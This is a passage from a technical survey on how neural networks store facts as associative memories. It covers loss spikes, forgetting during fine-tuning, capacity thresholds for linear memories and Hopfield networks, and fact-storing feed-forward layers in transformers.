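- e_3 = (0.96, −0.28) with output u_2 and frequency 0.3

The most frequent input, e_1, lies between two others, e_2 and e_3, that have the opposite output. Retrieval depends only on the vector q = W^T (u_1 − u_2), because the margins are q · e_1, −q · e_2 and −q · e_3. No q makes all three positive, since e_1 is a positive combination of e_2 and e_3. The best matrix therefore retrieves the correct output for e_1 and one neighbour, which together make up 70 percent of the data.

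| Choice of q | Margin of e_1 | Margin of e_2 | Margin of e_3 | Correct | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.37, 0), lowest loss | −0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 60% | 0.68 |
| (1, −10) | 1 | 1.84 | −3.76 | 70% | 1.30 |

Minimizing cross-entropy produces a matrix that fails to retrieve the most frequent pair. Every matrix that retrieves e_1 has a loss above 0.69, which is worse than an empty matrix's. Unlike accuracy, cross-entropy penalizes a mistake more when it is more confident. Separating e_1 from e_2 by a clear margin here requires a confident mistake on e_3, which adds more to the loss than a small mistake on e_1, even though e_1 is more common.

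Cabannes and colleagues found a stronger case with the same numbers of inputs, outputs and dimensions. The matrix with the lowest loss failed to retrieve the most frequent association, and its error rate was 27 percentage points above the best possible. In their example with 30 inputs in two dimensions, the gap was 22 points. In some of their runs, the model first learned the frequent pairs well, then lost some of them as the rare pairs began to influence the matrix.

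This outcome depends on the geometry of the embeddings. In another simulation, with five inputs and random embeddings in three dimensions, the model kept the most frequent pairs and failed on the rest. Two-dimensional examples prove that lower loss can come without higher accuracy, but they don't show how often this happens in a space with thousands of dimensions.

When the matrix is too small to store all the associations, the errors cannot all shrink to zero, so the oscillations caused by large gradient steps may not die out. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and Cao, 2024) shows that gradient descent can settle into a repeating cycle, even at step sizes that would be stable close to the minimum.

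### Spikes in a small transformer

Cabannes and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a simplified two-layer transformer trained on the trigger-character task, which an induction head can solve. They used 16,384 sequences of 256 tokens, with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, and trained on every sequence at each step.

The first experiment trained only the second layer's output matrix, with 64-dimensional embeddings and step sizes from 20 to 200. This setting is close to the theory's, except that the inputs are noisy. The margins mostly grew, and larger steps lowered the loss faster, with some spikes.

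They then trained all three matrices that the induction head needs, with widths of 64 and 128 and step sizes from 2 to 20. Large steps now made the loss spike more often but also made it much lower later in training. The output matrix's margins swung more at first, probably because its inputs changed as the attention matrices learned. Once the attention matrices had learned, the margins rose together. The wider model learned faster, as the theory predicts, because random embeddings overlap less in higher dimensions.

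The experiment shows that the predicted pattern can still appear in a model with several interacting memories. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because a wider model also has more weights. The tokens to be copied were also equally common, so the test provides little evidence about the imbalance that drives the two-pair spike.

### Optimizers and moving embeddings

The theory covers plain gradient descent on one matrix, without adaptive optimizers, momentum, normalization, noisy data, or changes in the embeddings and other layers. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a layer with attention, a feed-forward part and overlapping random embeddings, but avoids the oscillations by analysing only three gradient steps. In that analysis, a smaller embedding dimension, which packs the associations more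 tightly, requires more training data.

Loss spikes occur in large models, but it is less clear whether interference causes them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes spikes, including some late in training, in the pre-training of a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), a few tokens with losses above 100 accounted for most of the height of fast spikes. Skipping as little as 0.2 percent of tokens removed the major spikes but also made training converge less well. The loss in the two-pair example is similarly concentrated, with over 99 percent of it coming from the rare pair after the first step. But other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

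The optimizer Adam can also cause loss spikes, even without competition between associations. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that this estimate can decay while gradients are small, which makes the next steps too large. Averaging over a shorter period reduced the number of spikes in a language model with 187 million parameters.

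Momentum, which averages recent gradients, matters mainly when batches are large. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (Everett and Paquette, 2026) analyses a vocabulary in which each token has its own weights, so tokens don't interfere with one another. With large batches, the most frequent token limits the step size for all of them, so rare tokens learn slowly. Momentum raises that limit. A shared step size can therefore hold back rare tokens even when their embeddings don't overlap with those of common ones.

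The assumption of fixed random embeddings fits rare tokens better than frequent ones. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that only the 100 most frequent words completely lost their resemblance to their random starting vectors. Rarer words kept more of that resemblance to the end of training.

### Forgetting when the old pairs leave the data

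The spike in the two-pair example subsides because the rare pair stays in the training data and keeps producing updates. When a model is fine-tuned only on new facts, the old facts no longer produce updates. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* models fine-tuning with the same outer-product update, so a step on a new fact changes an old fact's scores in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The model forgets the old fact once these changes add up to more than the old fact's margin, so forgetting should increase with the overlap between keys.

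To test this, the study taught models which countries invented places were in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers. After a million new facts, accuracy on old facts fell by 39 percentage points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the identifiers. Another experiment, with 10,000 new facts, compared four degrees of overlap, measured before fine-tuning as the average cosine similarity to real cities in the last layer.

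| Names of the new places | Overlap with real cities | Drop on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order is exactly as predicted, which is good evidence for interference in real language models. The sizes fit less well, though the study claims to predict only the order. According to its formula, forgetting depends on the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old one. If the last-layer similarities in the table were those overlaps, a million identifiers should cause more forgetting than 10,000 realistic names, but they caused less. The similarities therefore can't be the overlaps in the formula.

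Normalization can make some of this forgetting reversible. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) build an associative memory with a normalization layer between two matrices. All its keys share a common component, so any two overlap by about α. The old facts form two sets, A and B, whose answers come from different halves of the vocabulary. Training then continues only on new facts, whose answers come from B's half. Recall of A collapses, partly recovers even though A never reappears in the data, and then slowly declines.

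1. At first, the errors on the new facts all push towards the same half of the vocabulary. Because the keys overlap, each step moves the hidden vectors of all facts in that direction, at a speed proportional to α. For the facts in A, answers from the wrong half now score highest.
2. Normalization fixes the length of each hidden vector, so a larger shared part leaves less room for the part specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared part gets in their way. Gradient descent shrinks it, and many of the facts in A become retrievable again.
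3. Small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating throughout. These cause the slow decline.

Without normalization, the collapse in this model is permanent. A transformer trained on invented biographies went through the same three phases. Subtracting the average change in the scores of A's facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. When the new facts gave invented people random attributes, recall of old facts dropped and then recovered. It didn't recover when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, perhaps because a product's name hints at the kind of company that makes it, so the shared shift stays useful. In both cases, removing the largest component from each weight update restored most of the lost facts. The model had therefore kept many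 facts that it could no longer retrieve, although this result comes from only one pretrained model.

Forgetting is harder to avoid when a model has little spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on Spanish while penalizing changes in their predictions on text that the models had generated themselves. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was close to capacity, and it got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. When a model has spare capacity, the penalty lets gradient descent correct damage to old associations, as the rare pair's continued presence does in the two-pair example. The penalty also made large steps safer. Without it, a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting, but the number of steps rose in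 inverse proportion to the learning rate.

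## How many associations can one matrix hold?

The capacity of a d-by-d matrix depends on the embeddings, the outputs and the retrieval rule. If the embeddings are perpendicular, the matrix holds at most d associations. If they are random and every input has its own output, it can hold close to d². If many inputs share a few outputs, capacity may drop to the order of d. These capacities are for top-1 retrieval, where the correct output must have the highest score. The matrix can hold more if the correct output only has to score near the top. A Hopfield network, which has to restore a whole pattern, holds far fewer items.

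### Distinct and shared outputs

At most d embeddings can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, which limits a matrix that relies on them to d associations. With random embeddings, the limit comes from the number of entries in W, which is d². *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proved that the Hebbian sum retrieves all n associations if no two inputs share an output and d² is larger than n times a power of log n. In the paper's experiments with linear memories trained with cross-entropy, n log n grew in proportion to d², where n is the largest number of associations a memory could learn with at least 99 percent accuracy.

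According to the paper, capacity may be as low as d when inputs share outputs. A small number of outputs means fewer competitors, but it also leaves much of the matrix unused. With two outputs, u_1 and u_2, retrieval depends only on the vector q = W^T (u_1 − u_2), which has d numbers, as in the earlier example with too little room. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that for random inputs with random labels, a suitable q usually exists for up to about 2d inputs and rarely for more. With M outputs, retrieval depends on only M − 1 such vectors.

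Each association also carries less information when there are few outputs. It carries one bit if there are two possible outputs and about 15.5 bits if there are 46,500. The same paper proves that a memory needs at least n log₂ M bits to store n random associations with M possible outputs without error. For d = 1,000, Cover's limit allows about 2,000 associations with two possible outputs, or 2,000 bits. The same matrix can hold 46,500 associations with distinct outputs, which is about 720,000 bits, or 0.72 bits per entry.

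Facts in language fall between these cases. Many people were born in Paris, but there are also thousands of other possible birthplaces.

### Restoring a whole pattern

A Hopfield network with N neurons has an N-by-N weight matrix, with a weight for each pair of neurons, but it stores only about 0.14N random patterns, or 140 for N = 1,000. Its capacity is this low mainly because retrieval has to restore the value of every neuron in the pattern instead of choosing one item from a list.

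Krotov and colleagues describe the usual test, which starts the network at a pattern it was meant to store and lets it run. The pattern counts as stored if the network stays there. With too many patterns, the network settles in states that no longer match them.

Krotov and Hopfield calculate how often a single neuron fails this test. In a network of N neurons, K stored patterns add noise with a typical size of sqrt(K/N) times the signal that keeps a neuron in its correct state. At K = 0.14N, the signal is 2.7 times the noise, and fewer than 0.5 percent of neurons flip. If all N neurons must stay correct, the limit falls to N/(2 log N) patterns, which is 72 for N = 1,000.

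The gap between 140 patterns and 46,500 associations is much smaller when measured in bits. A pattern of 1,000 on-off neurons has 1,000 bits, so 140 patterns have about 140,000 bits. The linear memory holds about 330 times as many items but only about five times as much information.

Dense associative memories store more patterns by changing how the network measures its match with them. Hopfield's network in effect adds up the squares of the overlaps between its current state and each stored pattern. Krotov and Hopfield raise the overlaps to a higher power q, which makes the closest pattern stand out more, and capacity with N neurons then grows as N^(q−1). *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) tested this for q = 3 by corrupting 15 percent of each pattern and checking whether the network recovered it. Capacity rose from 450 patterns with 100 neurons to 16,915 with 500.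 The fitted curve grew as N^2.23, slightly faster than the predicted N².

Replacing the power with an exponential makes capacity exponential in N, but *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) points out that evaluating the energy function then takes exponentially many operations. With attention's usual scaling of dot products, capacity is exponential in about sqrt(N) instead.

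These capacities don't apply to a single matrix, because a dense memory compares its state with every stored pattern and so has to keep them all. The 16,915 patterns of 500 neurons contain 8.5 million numbers, whereas Hopfield's matrix for 500 neurons has 250,000 entries. The nonlinear function reduces interference, but much of the extra capacity comes from storing more numbers.

### Where the logarithm comes from

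By the earlier estimate for a Hebbian sum of n random pairs, the correct score is about one and wrong scores have a typical size of sqrt(n)/d. What matters for retrieval is the largest of them. The largest of n independent, normally distributed numbers is about sqrt(2 log n) times their typical size. The strongest competitor therefore scores about

sqrt(2 n log n) / d

This has to stay below one, so we need d² > 2 n log n.

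With d = 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, the highest wrong score is about 0.43. At 46,500 pairs it reaches 1, although a typical wrong score is only 0.22.

The logarithm comes from requiring the correct output to score higher than every competitor. But the argument covers only a typical input in a Hebbian memory. It doesn't rule out another matrix that holds more.

### The exact limit

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Barnfield and colleagues proved that the same constant, 2, is the exact threshold for any linear memory. They assume that every input has its own output and that all embeddings are independent normal vectors. As n and d grow:

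- If d²/(n log n) stays above 2, some matrix retrieves all n associations, with a probability that approaches one.
- If it stays below 2, the probability that any such matrix exists approaches zero, even if we choose W with full knowledge of the embeddings.

An earlier version of the paper had upper and lower bounds that didn't meet. The researchers used ChatGPT to help close the gap.

They also proved that the plain Hebbian sum works if d²/(n log n) stays above 8. It needs a larger matrix because its correct scores vary too, with an average of one and the same spread, sqrt(n)/d, as the wrong scores. When the ratio is 8, the highest wrong score for a typical input and the lowest of the n correct scores are both about 0.5. At lower ratios, some input is likely to fail. Barnfield and colleagues state that 8 can't be improved for the Hebbian sum, and a calculation in *Factual recall in linear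 associative memories* that treats the scores as independent gives the same limit.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that a matrix retrieving every pair exists above 2. Between 2 and 8, the Hebbian sum already retrieves most pairs, so they correct only the pairs it misses.

1. They split the coordinates of every embedding into a large block and a small one, whose share of the coordinates shrinks to zero as n grows.
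2. In the large block, they store all the pairs as a Hebbian sum and calculate every margin.
3. They list the inputs whose margin is below a small positive number γ. The proportion of such inputs also shrinks to zero.
4. In the small block, they add one outer product for each listed pair, weighted to raise its margin to about 2γ.

The two blocks are independent, and the repair involves few pairs, so it causes too little interference to push any margin below zero.

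This is a proof for very large n, not a practical method. The small block has about d/(log n)^(1/8) coordinates, which would be about 740 of the 1,000 for d = 1,000 and 46,500 pairs.

**Proof that none exists below 2.** The earlier example of Ada and Ben showed that four inequalities couldn't all hold, because adding them in pairs gave a contradiction. Barnfield and colleagues use the same idea on a larger scale. For input i to beat competitor j, W has to satisfy

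(u_i − u_j)^T W e_i > 0

Suppose there are positive weights λ_ij for which the sum of the matrices λ_ij (u_i − u_j) e_i^T is zero. Then the sum of the margins with the same weights is zero for every W. But if W retrieved every association, all the margins would be positive, and so would their weighted sum. Finding such weights therefore proves that no W can retrieve every association.

Building such weights requires competitors that point unusually far in a particular direction for each input. With c = d²/(n log n), a random output does so with probability at least roughly n^(−c/2). The proof restricts the choice to a pool of only about n/(log n)² outputs, but this pool still contains enough such competitors when c < 2 and n is large. These competitors bring the weighted sum close to zero, and small changes to the weights then cancel the remainder exactly.

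### Why small memories hold more than the formula says

The threshold is a limit for large n, and trained matrices approach it slowly. Barnfield and colleagues trained matrices of several sizes with a very weak penalty on large weights. Near capacity, the best margins are small, so the weights must grow to keep the loss low. The researchers therefore took the peak in weight size as a sign of the transition. The peak came at a higher load than the theorem's limit, and the excess shrank only slowly as d grew.

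They conjecture a more precise formula:

d² ≈ n (2 log n − 3 log log n)

The formula comes from a simplified model in which comparisons are independent. It fits the simulations well, with a measured coefficient of −2.97 compared with −3 in the formula. The table applies these results to d = 1,000.

| Type of memory | Condition | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular embeddings | n ≤ d | 1,000 |
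| Hebbian sum | d² > 8 n log n | 13,200 |
| Best matrix, proved limit for large n | d² > 2 n log n | 46,500 |
| Best matrix, conjectured correction | d² > n (2 log n − 3 log log n) | 66,700 |

The conjectured correction adds more than 40 percent, so the leading formula is only roughly accurate at this size. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* also found that trained matrices stored more than the limit suggests. It measured the critical value of n log n/d² for dimensions up to 512 and extrapolated to infinite d, obtaining 0.50 ± 0.01, which agrees with the theorem.

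The main assumption behind these results is that embeddings are random. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* points out that normally distributed embeddings may vary more in some directions than in others without changing the threshold, as long as they span the whole space. The best matrix can correct for this uneven variation, but a plain Hebbian sum does not. Barnfield and colleagues leave open how much of their theory holds for other kinds of embeddings, including the important case of groups of words with related meanings.

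### How the best matrix beats the Hebbian sum

A Hebbian sum gives some pairs much larger margins than they need while others fail. The best matrix distributes the margins more evenly. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* shows this by rescaling the scores so that the wrong ones have a standard deviation of one. The highest of n wrong scores is then about sqrt(2 log n), or 4.6 for 46,500 pairs.

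With d = 1,000 and 46,500 pairs, the correct scores of a Hebbian sum also average 4.6 on this scale, with a spread of one. A large share therefore fall below the level of the strongest competitor, while others are well above it. The theory predicts that in the best matrix, nearly all correct scores are just above that level.

In trained memories with d = 150, the wrong scores kept a normal distribution at low, medium and high loads. Training therefore raised the correct scores into the upper tail of that distribution without pushing the wrong ones down. Below capacity, the correct scores varied much less than the wrong ones, but the correct scores spread out noticeably once the load exceeded capacity.

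This result is consistent with cross-entropy training, in which the gradient updates for a pair shrink as its margin grows. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that a Hebbian sum would store poorly.

### A model in which inputs don't share competitors

The original problem is hard to analyse because all inputs share the same outputs, so an output vector that scores highly for one input also affects the scores for others. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* therefore introduced a decoupled model, in which every input has its own independent list of n outputs.

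A short calculation then explains the size of the threshold. For a fixed matrix, the correct output is equally likely to take any place in its list, so it comes first with probability 1/n. All n inputs succeed with probability

(1/n)^n = exp(−n log n)

The matrix has d² adjustable entries to overcome these odds, so the transition should occur when n log n is proportional to d². A fuller calculation using methods from statistical physics puts the transition at n log n/d² = 1/2. The matrices that retrieve every pair form a cone, which narrows as the number of pairs grows and disappears there.

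The paper compared the decoupled model with real memories after training to check whether they behave alike. Their accuracy curves were nearly identical, and their score distributions matched. The learned matrices also had similar singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of its main directions. The comparison stopped at d = 150 because the decoupled model has to store a separate list of outputs for every input.

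Proofs have since confirmed that the two thresholds are equal for full-rank matrices. The experiments remain the main evidence that the two models also store pairs in the same way.

### Matrices of limited rank

An attention matrix is a product of two thinner matrices, so its rank m is usually well below d. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* showed that a rank-m matrix can store close to md associations. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* gives exact thresholds when m is a fixed fraction of d.

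| Rank | n log n/d² at the threshold | Pairs for d = 1,000 | Weights in the thin matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/4 | 0.31 | 30,000 | 500,000 |
| d/2 | 0.46 | 43,000 | 1,000,000 |
| d | 0.50 | 46,500 | 1,000,000 (as a single matrix) |

At capacity, the singular values of the best full-rank matrix have the same distribution as those of a random matrix, and those of the best rank-m matrix have the distribution of only the largest m. The formula gives a threshold for rank m equal to half the share that these m values contribute to the sum of all the squared singular values. The largest quarter contribute 62 percent, which gives 0.31 for rank d/4. The largest half contribute 89 percent, which gives 0.45 for rank d/2, slightly less than the paper's rounded 0.46.

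Capacity therefore falls by a smaller factor than rank does. A single attention head commonly has rank d/32, for which the formula gives a threshold of about 0.056, roughly one ninth of the full-rank value. The head's two thin matrices together have only one sixteenth as many weights as a full matrix, so it has more capacity per weight.

For the decoupled model, the paper proves these thresholds for every fixed fraction m/d. For the original problem, it proves that a rank-m matrix can store every association below the threshold. Storing them all above the threshold has been proved impossible only for full rank, by Barnfield and colleagues. Their certificate rules out all matrices at once and can't account for a limit on rank, while the proof for lower ranks needs the decoupled model's independent output lists. In experiments at ranks d/4 and d/2, however, the two models' transitions were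 indistinguishable.

All these thresholds apply to the best possible matrix. They do not cover the matrix an optimizer reaches after a few steps, or the capacity of layers with a nonlinearity.

### When a place near the top is enough

The output of one matrix in a transformer usually isn't the final answer, because later layers can still choose among several candidates. Barnfield and colleagues therefore also studied a weaker rule, which requires the correct output to score higher than the average of the k highest-scoring wrong outputs. At most k − 1 wrong outputs can then score above the correct one. They use the average instead of the k-th highest wrong score because this keeps the training problem convex.

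If k is a fixed fraction of all the outputs, the logarithm disappears, and a memory can hold a number of associations proportional to d². The single strongest competitor's score grows as outputs are added, at sqrt(2 log n) times the typical wrong score, but the strongest 1 percent of competitors average about 2.7 times the typical wrong score however many outputs there are.

The table applies their formulas to d = 1,000. The last column gives the lowest rank the theory predicts for a correct output just below the limit. This rank is better than the rule requires, because an output that beats the average of a group also beats many of its members.

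| Competitors in the average | n/d² at the limit | Pairs | Lowest predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 15% | 0.29 | 294,000 | about 18,000th |
| Strongest 1% | 0.12 | 123,000 | about 470th |
| Strongest 0.1% | 0.08 | 81,000 | about 30th |

The first row has more than six times as many pairs as the top-1 limit of 46,500, but 18,000 candidates are too many for a shortlist. The last row is more useful, though its advantage over top-1 retrieval is small if the conjectured 66,700 is right. For any fixed fraction, the list gets longer as the number of outputs grows. Barnfield and colleagues leave open what happens when the fraction shrinks with n, as it would for a list of fixed length, such as ten candidates. The theory also allows a vanishing fraction of the inputs to miss the target.

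Simulations with d = 600 agreed well with the theory. With 0.28 d² pairs and the 15 percent rule, the theory predicts that correct outputs almost never rank below the top 5.4 percent. The researchers estimate that in a Hebbian sum at the same load, 39 percent of correct outputs would rank below the top 5.4 percent, and 10 percent would rank below the top 27 percent. The median correct output would rank higher in the Hebbian sum, in the top 3 percent. As with top-1 retrieval, training reduces unnecessarily large margins on some pairs to improve the ranks of others.

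There is some evidence that language models work with candidates in this way. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that the right answer ranked low in the subject's vector before attention moved it to the top. But many layers contribute to that vector, so the measurement doesn't show that any single matrix stores more pairs than it could retrieve exactly.

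## How many facts can a feed-forward layer or a whole transformer hold?

A feed-forward layer with m neurons and d-dimensional inputs can store close to md associations, so its capacity is roughly proportional to its number of weights. A one-layer transformer can store a similar number of facts per weight, using its attention weights, its feed-forward weights or both. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, no scheme can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Experiments on trained transformers have measured between about 0.8 and 4 bits of stored information per parameter, depending on the data and the length of training.

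### How random neurons suppress interference

The distributed construction in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, introduced earlier, gives every neuron a random key and spreads each association over all the neurons. The entries of each key k_r are independent and normally distributed with variance one. The value of neuron r is

v_r = (1/m) sum over i of h_q(k_r · e_i) u_(i)

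where u_(i) is the correct output for input i and h_q is the q-th Hermite polynomial, a fixed polynomial of degree q. The first three are z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6. For an input x, the layer multiplies each value by f(k_r · x) and adds up the results. The output therefore contains u_(i) with the weight

average over r of h_q(k_r · e_i) f(k_r · x)

Hermite polynomials simplify this average. If a and b are unit vectors and k is a random key, the expected value of h_p(k · a) h_q(k · b) is (a · b)^q when p = q and zero otherwise. So if we write f as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, only its degree-q term affects the expected value. If that term is nonzero and there are many neurons, the weight of u_(i) is close to a constant times (e_i · x)^q.

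Higher powers make interference much smaller. The table gives the typical score of a wrong output, scaled so that the correct score is one, for d = 1,000, a million stored pairs and an unlimited number of neurons.

| Power q | Typical wrong score |
|---|---|
| 1 (linear memory) | 1 |
| 2 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.004 |

A real layer has a second source of error, because an average over m random neurons only approximates the expected value. Before the division by m, each neuron's value is a sum of n output embeddings with random weights, and its dot product with a wrong output is typically about sqrt(n/d) in size. Averaging over m neurons reduces this to about sqrt(n/(md)). Raising q doesn't reduce this error, so md has to be larger than n. As with a single matrix, the correct output has to score higher than the highest of the many wrong ones, which adds a logarithmic factor.

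The formal proof assumes that f is a polynomial and stores the associations partly in small changes to the keys. It also requires md to exceed n by a factor of a high power of log n. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) puts that power at twelve, which makes the factor more than 10^13 for a million associations. The theorem therefore describes how capacity grows, but it can't predict the capacity of an actual layer.

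Trained layers did far better. In experiments with ReLU layers and random embeddings, the largest n a layer could learn satisfied n log n ∝ md. When all the inputs shared 32 outputs, the largest n was proportional to md. A linear memory would waste most of its matrix in that case (see the previous section), but a feed-forward layer can also use the md weights in its keys.

### Storing facts in attention or in the feed-forward layer

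The same paper examines how large a one-layer transformer must be to answer questions about S subjects and R relations, or SR facts in total. As described earlier, the input contains a subject and a relation among noise tokens. Each relation has its own set of up to D possible answers. The paper proves that both of its constructions can reach 100 percent accuracy.

In the first solution, attention stores the facts by adding up the answers that fit the subject and those that fit the relation. In the second, attention only gathers the subject and relation embeddings, and the feed-forward layer stores the facts. The table lists the size conditions without logarithmic factors, where H is the number of heads and d_h is the dimension of each head.

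| Where the facts are | Embedding dimension | Attention | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | d ≥ max(R, D) | H d_h ≥ S + R | Not needed |
| Feed-forward layer | d ≥ 1 | H d_h ≥ S + R | md ≥ SR, and m at least the number of facts that share an answer |

Both solutions need H d_h ≥ S + R. The first needs it because each head is limited to about d_h tokens. The second combines several heads into the equivalent of one full-rank head for each group of tokens, and each group can contain only about d tokens.

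The first solution has a condition on d because it stores sums of answers. Each subject's stored output is a sum of R answers and each relation's is a sum of up to D, but a d-dimensional vector can hold only about d answers before they become hard to tell apart. This makes the solution inefficient when relations have many possible answers. For example, 10,000 subjects and 100 relations give a million facts. Attention needs about four million weights, or four per fact, if each relation has 100 possible answers, and about 400 million if each has 10,000. The feed-forward solution needs md to be about a million in both cases, although its heads still have to recognize all 10,100 subjects and relations.

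To test the theory, the researchers trained transformers with different proportions of attention and feed-forward weights. They counted a set of facts as stored if accuracy reached 99 percent. Across a wide range of model shapes, the largest set a model could store grew in proportion to its total parameter count. The trend held both when every subject had its own answer to each relation and when there were many more subjects than relations.

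Another experiment fixed the data at S = R = 32 and D = 8, or 1,024 facts, and varied the numbers of attention and feed-forward weights separately. A model with fewer feed-forward weights could still reach nearly perfect accuracy if it had more attention weights, and vice versa. But attention still had to be large enough, as the condition on H d_h predicts.

These results support the claim that either part can store facts and that gradient descent can use both at once. They don't show that the trained models use the two constructions. The paper leaves open whether larger models rely on similar ones.

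### A lower bound from counting bits

A model can't store more information than its weights have room for. Suppose the D possible answers to each relation are random tokens from a vocabulary of N, and each subject's answer is a random choice among them. To answer every question correctly, a model needs at least

SR log₂ D + (1 − c) RD log₂(N/D) bits

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of specifying one of D answers for each fact. The second is the cost of specifying which tokens are possible answers to each relation. With a million people, ten relations, 1,000 possible answers to each and a vocabulary of 50,000, the first term is about 100 million bits and the second is at most 56,000.

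The bound is in bits because a single number with unlimited precision could hold any amount of information. Other researchers have shown that a network can memorize n labels with only about sqrt(n) parameters, but each parameter then needs about sqrt(n) bits. The associative memories need much less precision. The Hebbian sum still retrieves every pair when each matrix entry is rounded to a number of bits proportional to log d. With low-precision weights, the number of parameters must grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The feed-forward construction is therefore close to optimal, and so is the attention construction when relations have few answers.

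This bound treats the embeddings as fixed before anyone chooses the facts. It doesn't count information that training could store in the embeddings themselves.

### More efficient constructions

Dugan and colleagues removed the large power of the logarithm. For n associations with M possible outputs, their construction needs on the order of n log M parameters if the output embeddings are well separated. This matches the lower bound for weights with a fixed number of bits. It has two parts:

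1. Each output gets a short code, a random projection of a vector that selects that output. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so a code needs only about log M numbers for the right output to score highest after a matrix expands the code back to d dimensions.
2. A gated feed-forward layer maps each input exactly to the code of its output. Its gates are random. The layer's output is then linear in the remaining weights, which we can find by solving a system of linear equations.

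The layer needs about two weights for each number in a code. Without codes, it would have to produce all d numbers of an output vector for each input, which would take on the order of nd weights.

The vector that best selects an output isn't always its own embedding. If two output embeddings are e and 2e, the first scores higher only for vectors that point away from e. Dugan and colleagues therefore measure how separable a set of output embeddings is by the largest margin any choice of selecting vectors could achieve, after adjusting for the vectors' lengths. The number of parameters in their construction is inversely proportional to the square of this measure. The measure also explained over 97 percent of the variation in the size of trained layers.

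*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reaches a similar rate with a simpler layer. Each neuron multiplies the dot products of the input with two random vectors, and the output matrix is a Hebbian sum over the resulting activations. On average this squares the overlaps, so it is the case q = 2. Squaring is usually enough, because as long as m is well below d², the error from having too few neurons is larger than the remaining interference. The paper proves that the smallest margin is at least

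1 − C sqrt(n log n/(md))

for some constant C, so the layer needs on the order of n log n parameters.

The paper's title comes from another result, that any feed-forward layer equals a Hebbian sum over its hidden activations once they are rescaled. This also holds for a layer with random weights, so it isn't evidence about what training stores.

The table compares the constructions with layers trained by gradient descent. The "kernel-based" construction is the one with random keys and Hermite polynomials. The best version in *MLPs are Hebbians* gets its matrices from a least-squares fit to the embeddings.

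| Construction | Proven order of parameters | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel-based | n (log M)^12 | 5 to 150 times Dugan and colleagues' construction |
| Dugan and colleagues | n log M | About 20 times a trained layer |
| *MLPs are Hebbians*, best version | n log n (proven for the simple version) | 6 to 10 times a trained layer, but at most 3 times inside a transformer |

Inside a transformer, the kernel-based construction needed 15 to 63 times as many parameters as the best version in *MLPs are Hebbians*. The newer constructions explain how the size of a trained layer grows with the number of facts, but they don't fully explain its efficiency. Dugan and colleagues narrowed the gap between their construction and a fully trained layer from about 20-fold to about 4-fold by using gradient descent to find both parts of the construction.

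### When a transformer can use the stored facts

A layer that retrieves every fact from exact inputs can still be useless inside a transformer, because attention always mixes a little of every other token into the layer's input. The error this adds to the input grows with the number of irrelevant tokens in the text.

A layer tolerates more input error when its margins are larger and its Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, is smaller. If the input is off by a distance ε, the output moves by at most Lε, and the gap between the scores of outputs i and j, with embeddings u_i and u_j, changes by at most Lε |u_i − u_j|. For perpendicular output embeddings of length one, |u_i − u_j| is about 1.41. With a margin of 0.5 and an input error of 0.1, the layer still retrieves the right output if L is below about 3.5.

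*MLPs are Hebbians* tested this by inserting frozen layers into a trained attention-only transformer. The layers stored every fact as soon as the smallest margin was positive, but the transformer often answered incorrectly until the margins were clearly above zero.

Dugan and colleagues found a related conflict between capacity and usability. Rescaling the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions lets a layer store more facts, but it also increases the layer's Lipschitz constant, and transformers retrieved a smaller share of the facts from such layers. They suspect that a large Lipschitz constant makes it harder to train the transformer around the layer. *MLPs are Hebbians* emphasizes noise from attention instead, and both effects could contribute.

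To check that a transformer used the inserted layer, Dugan and colleagues trained the transformer and then replaced the layer with one that stored different facts. If attention had memorized the old answers, accuracy on the new ones would be low. Accuracy was above 99 percent, but only after they removed the residual connections, used the same embeddings for the transformer and the layer, froze the normalization before the layer, and fixed the value and output matrices of attention to the identity.

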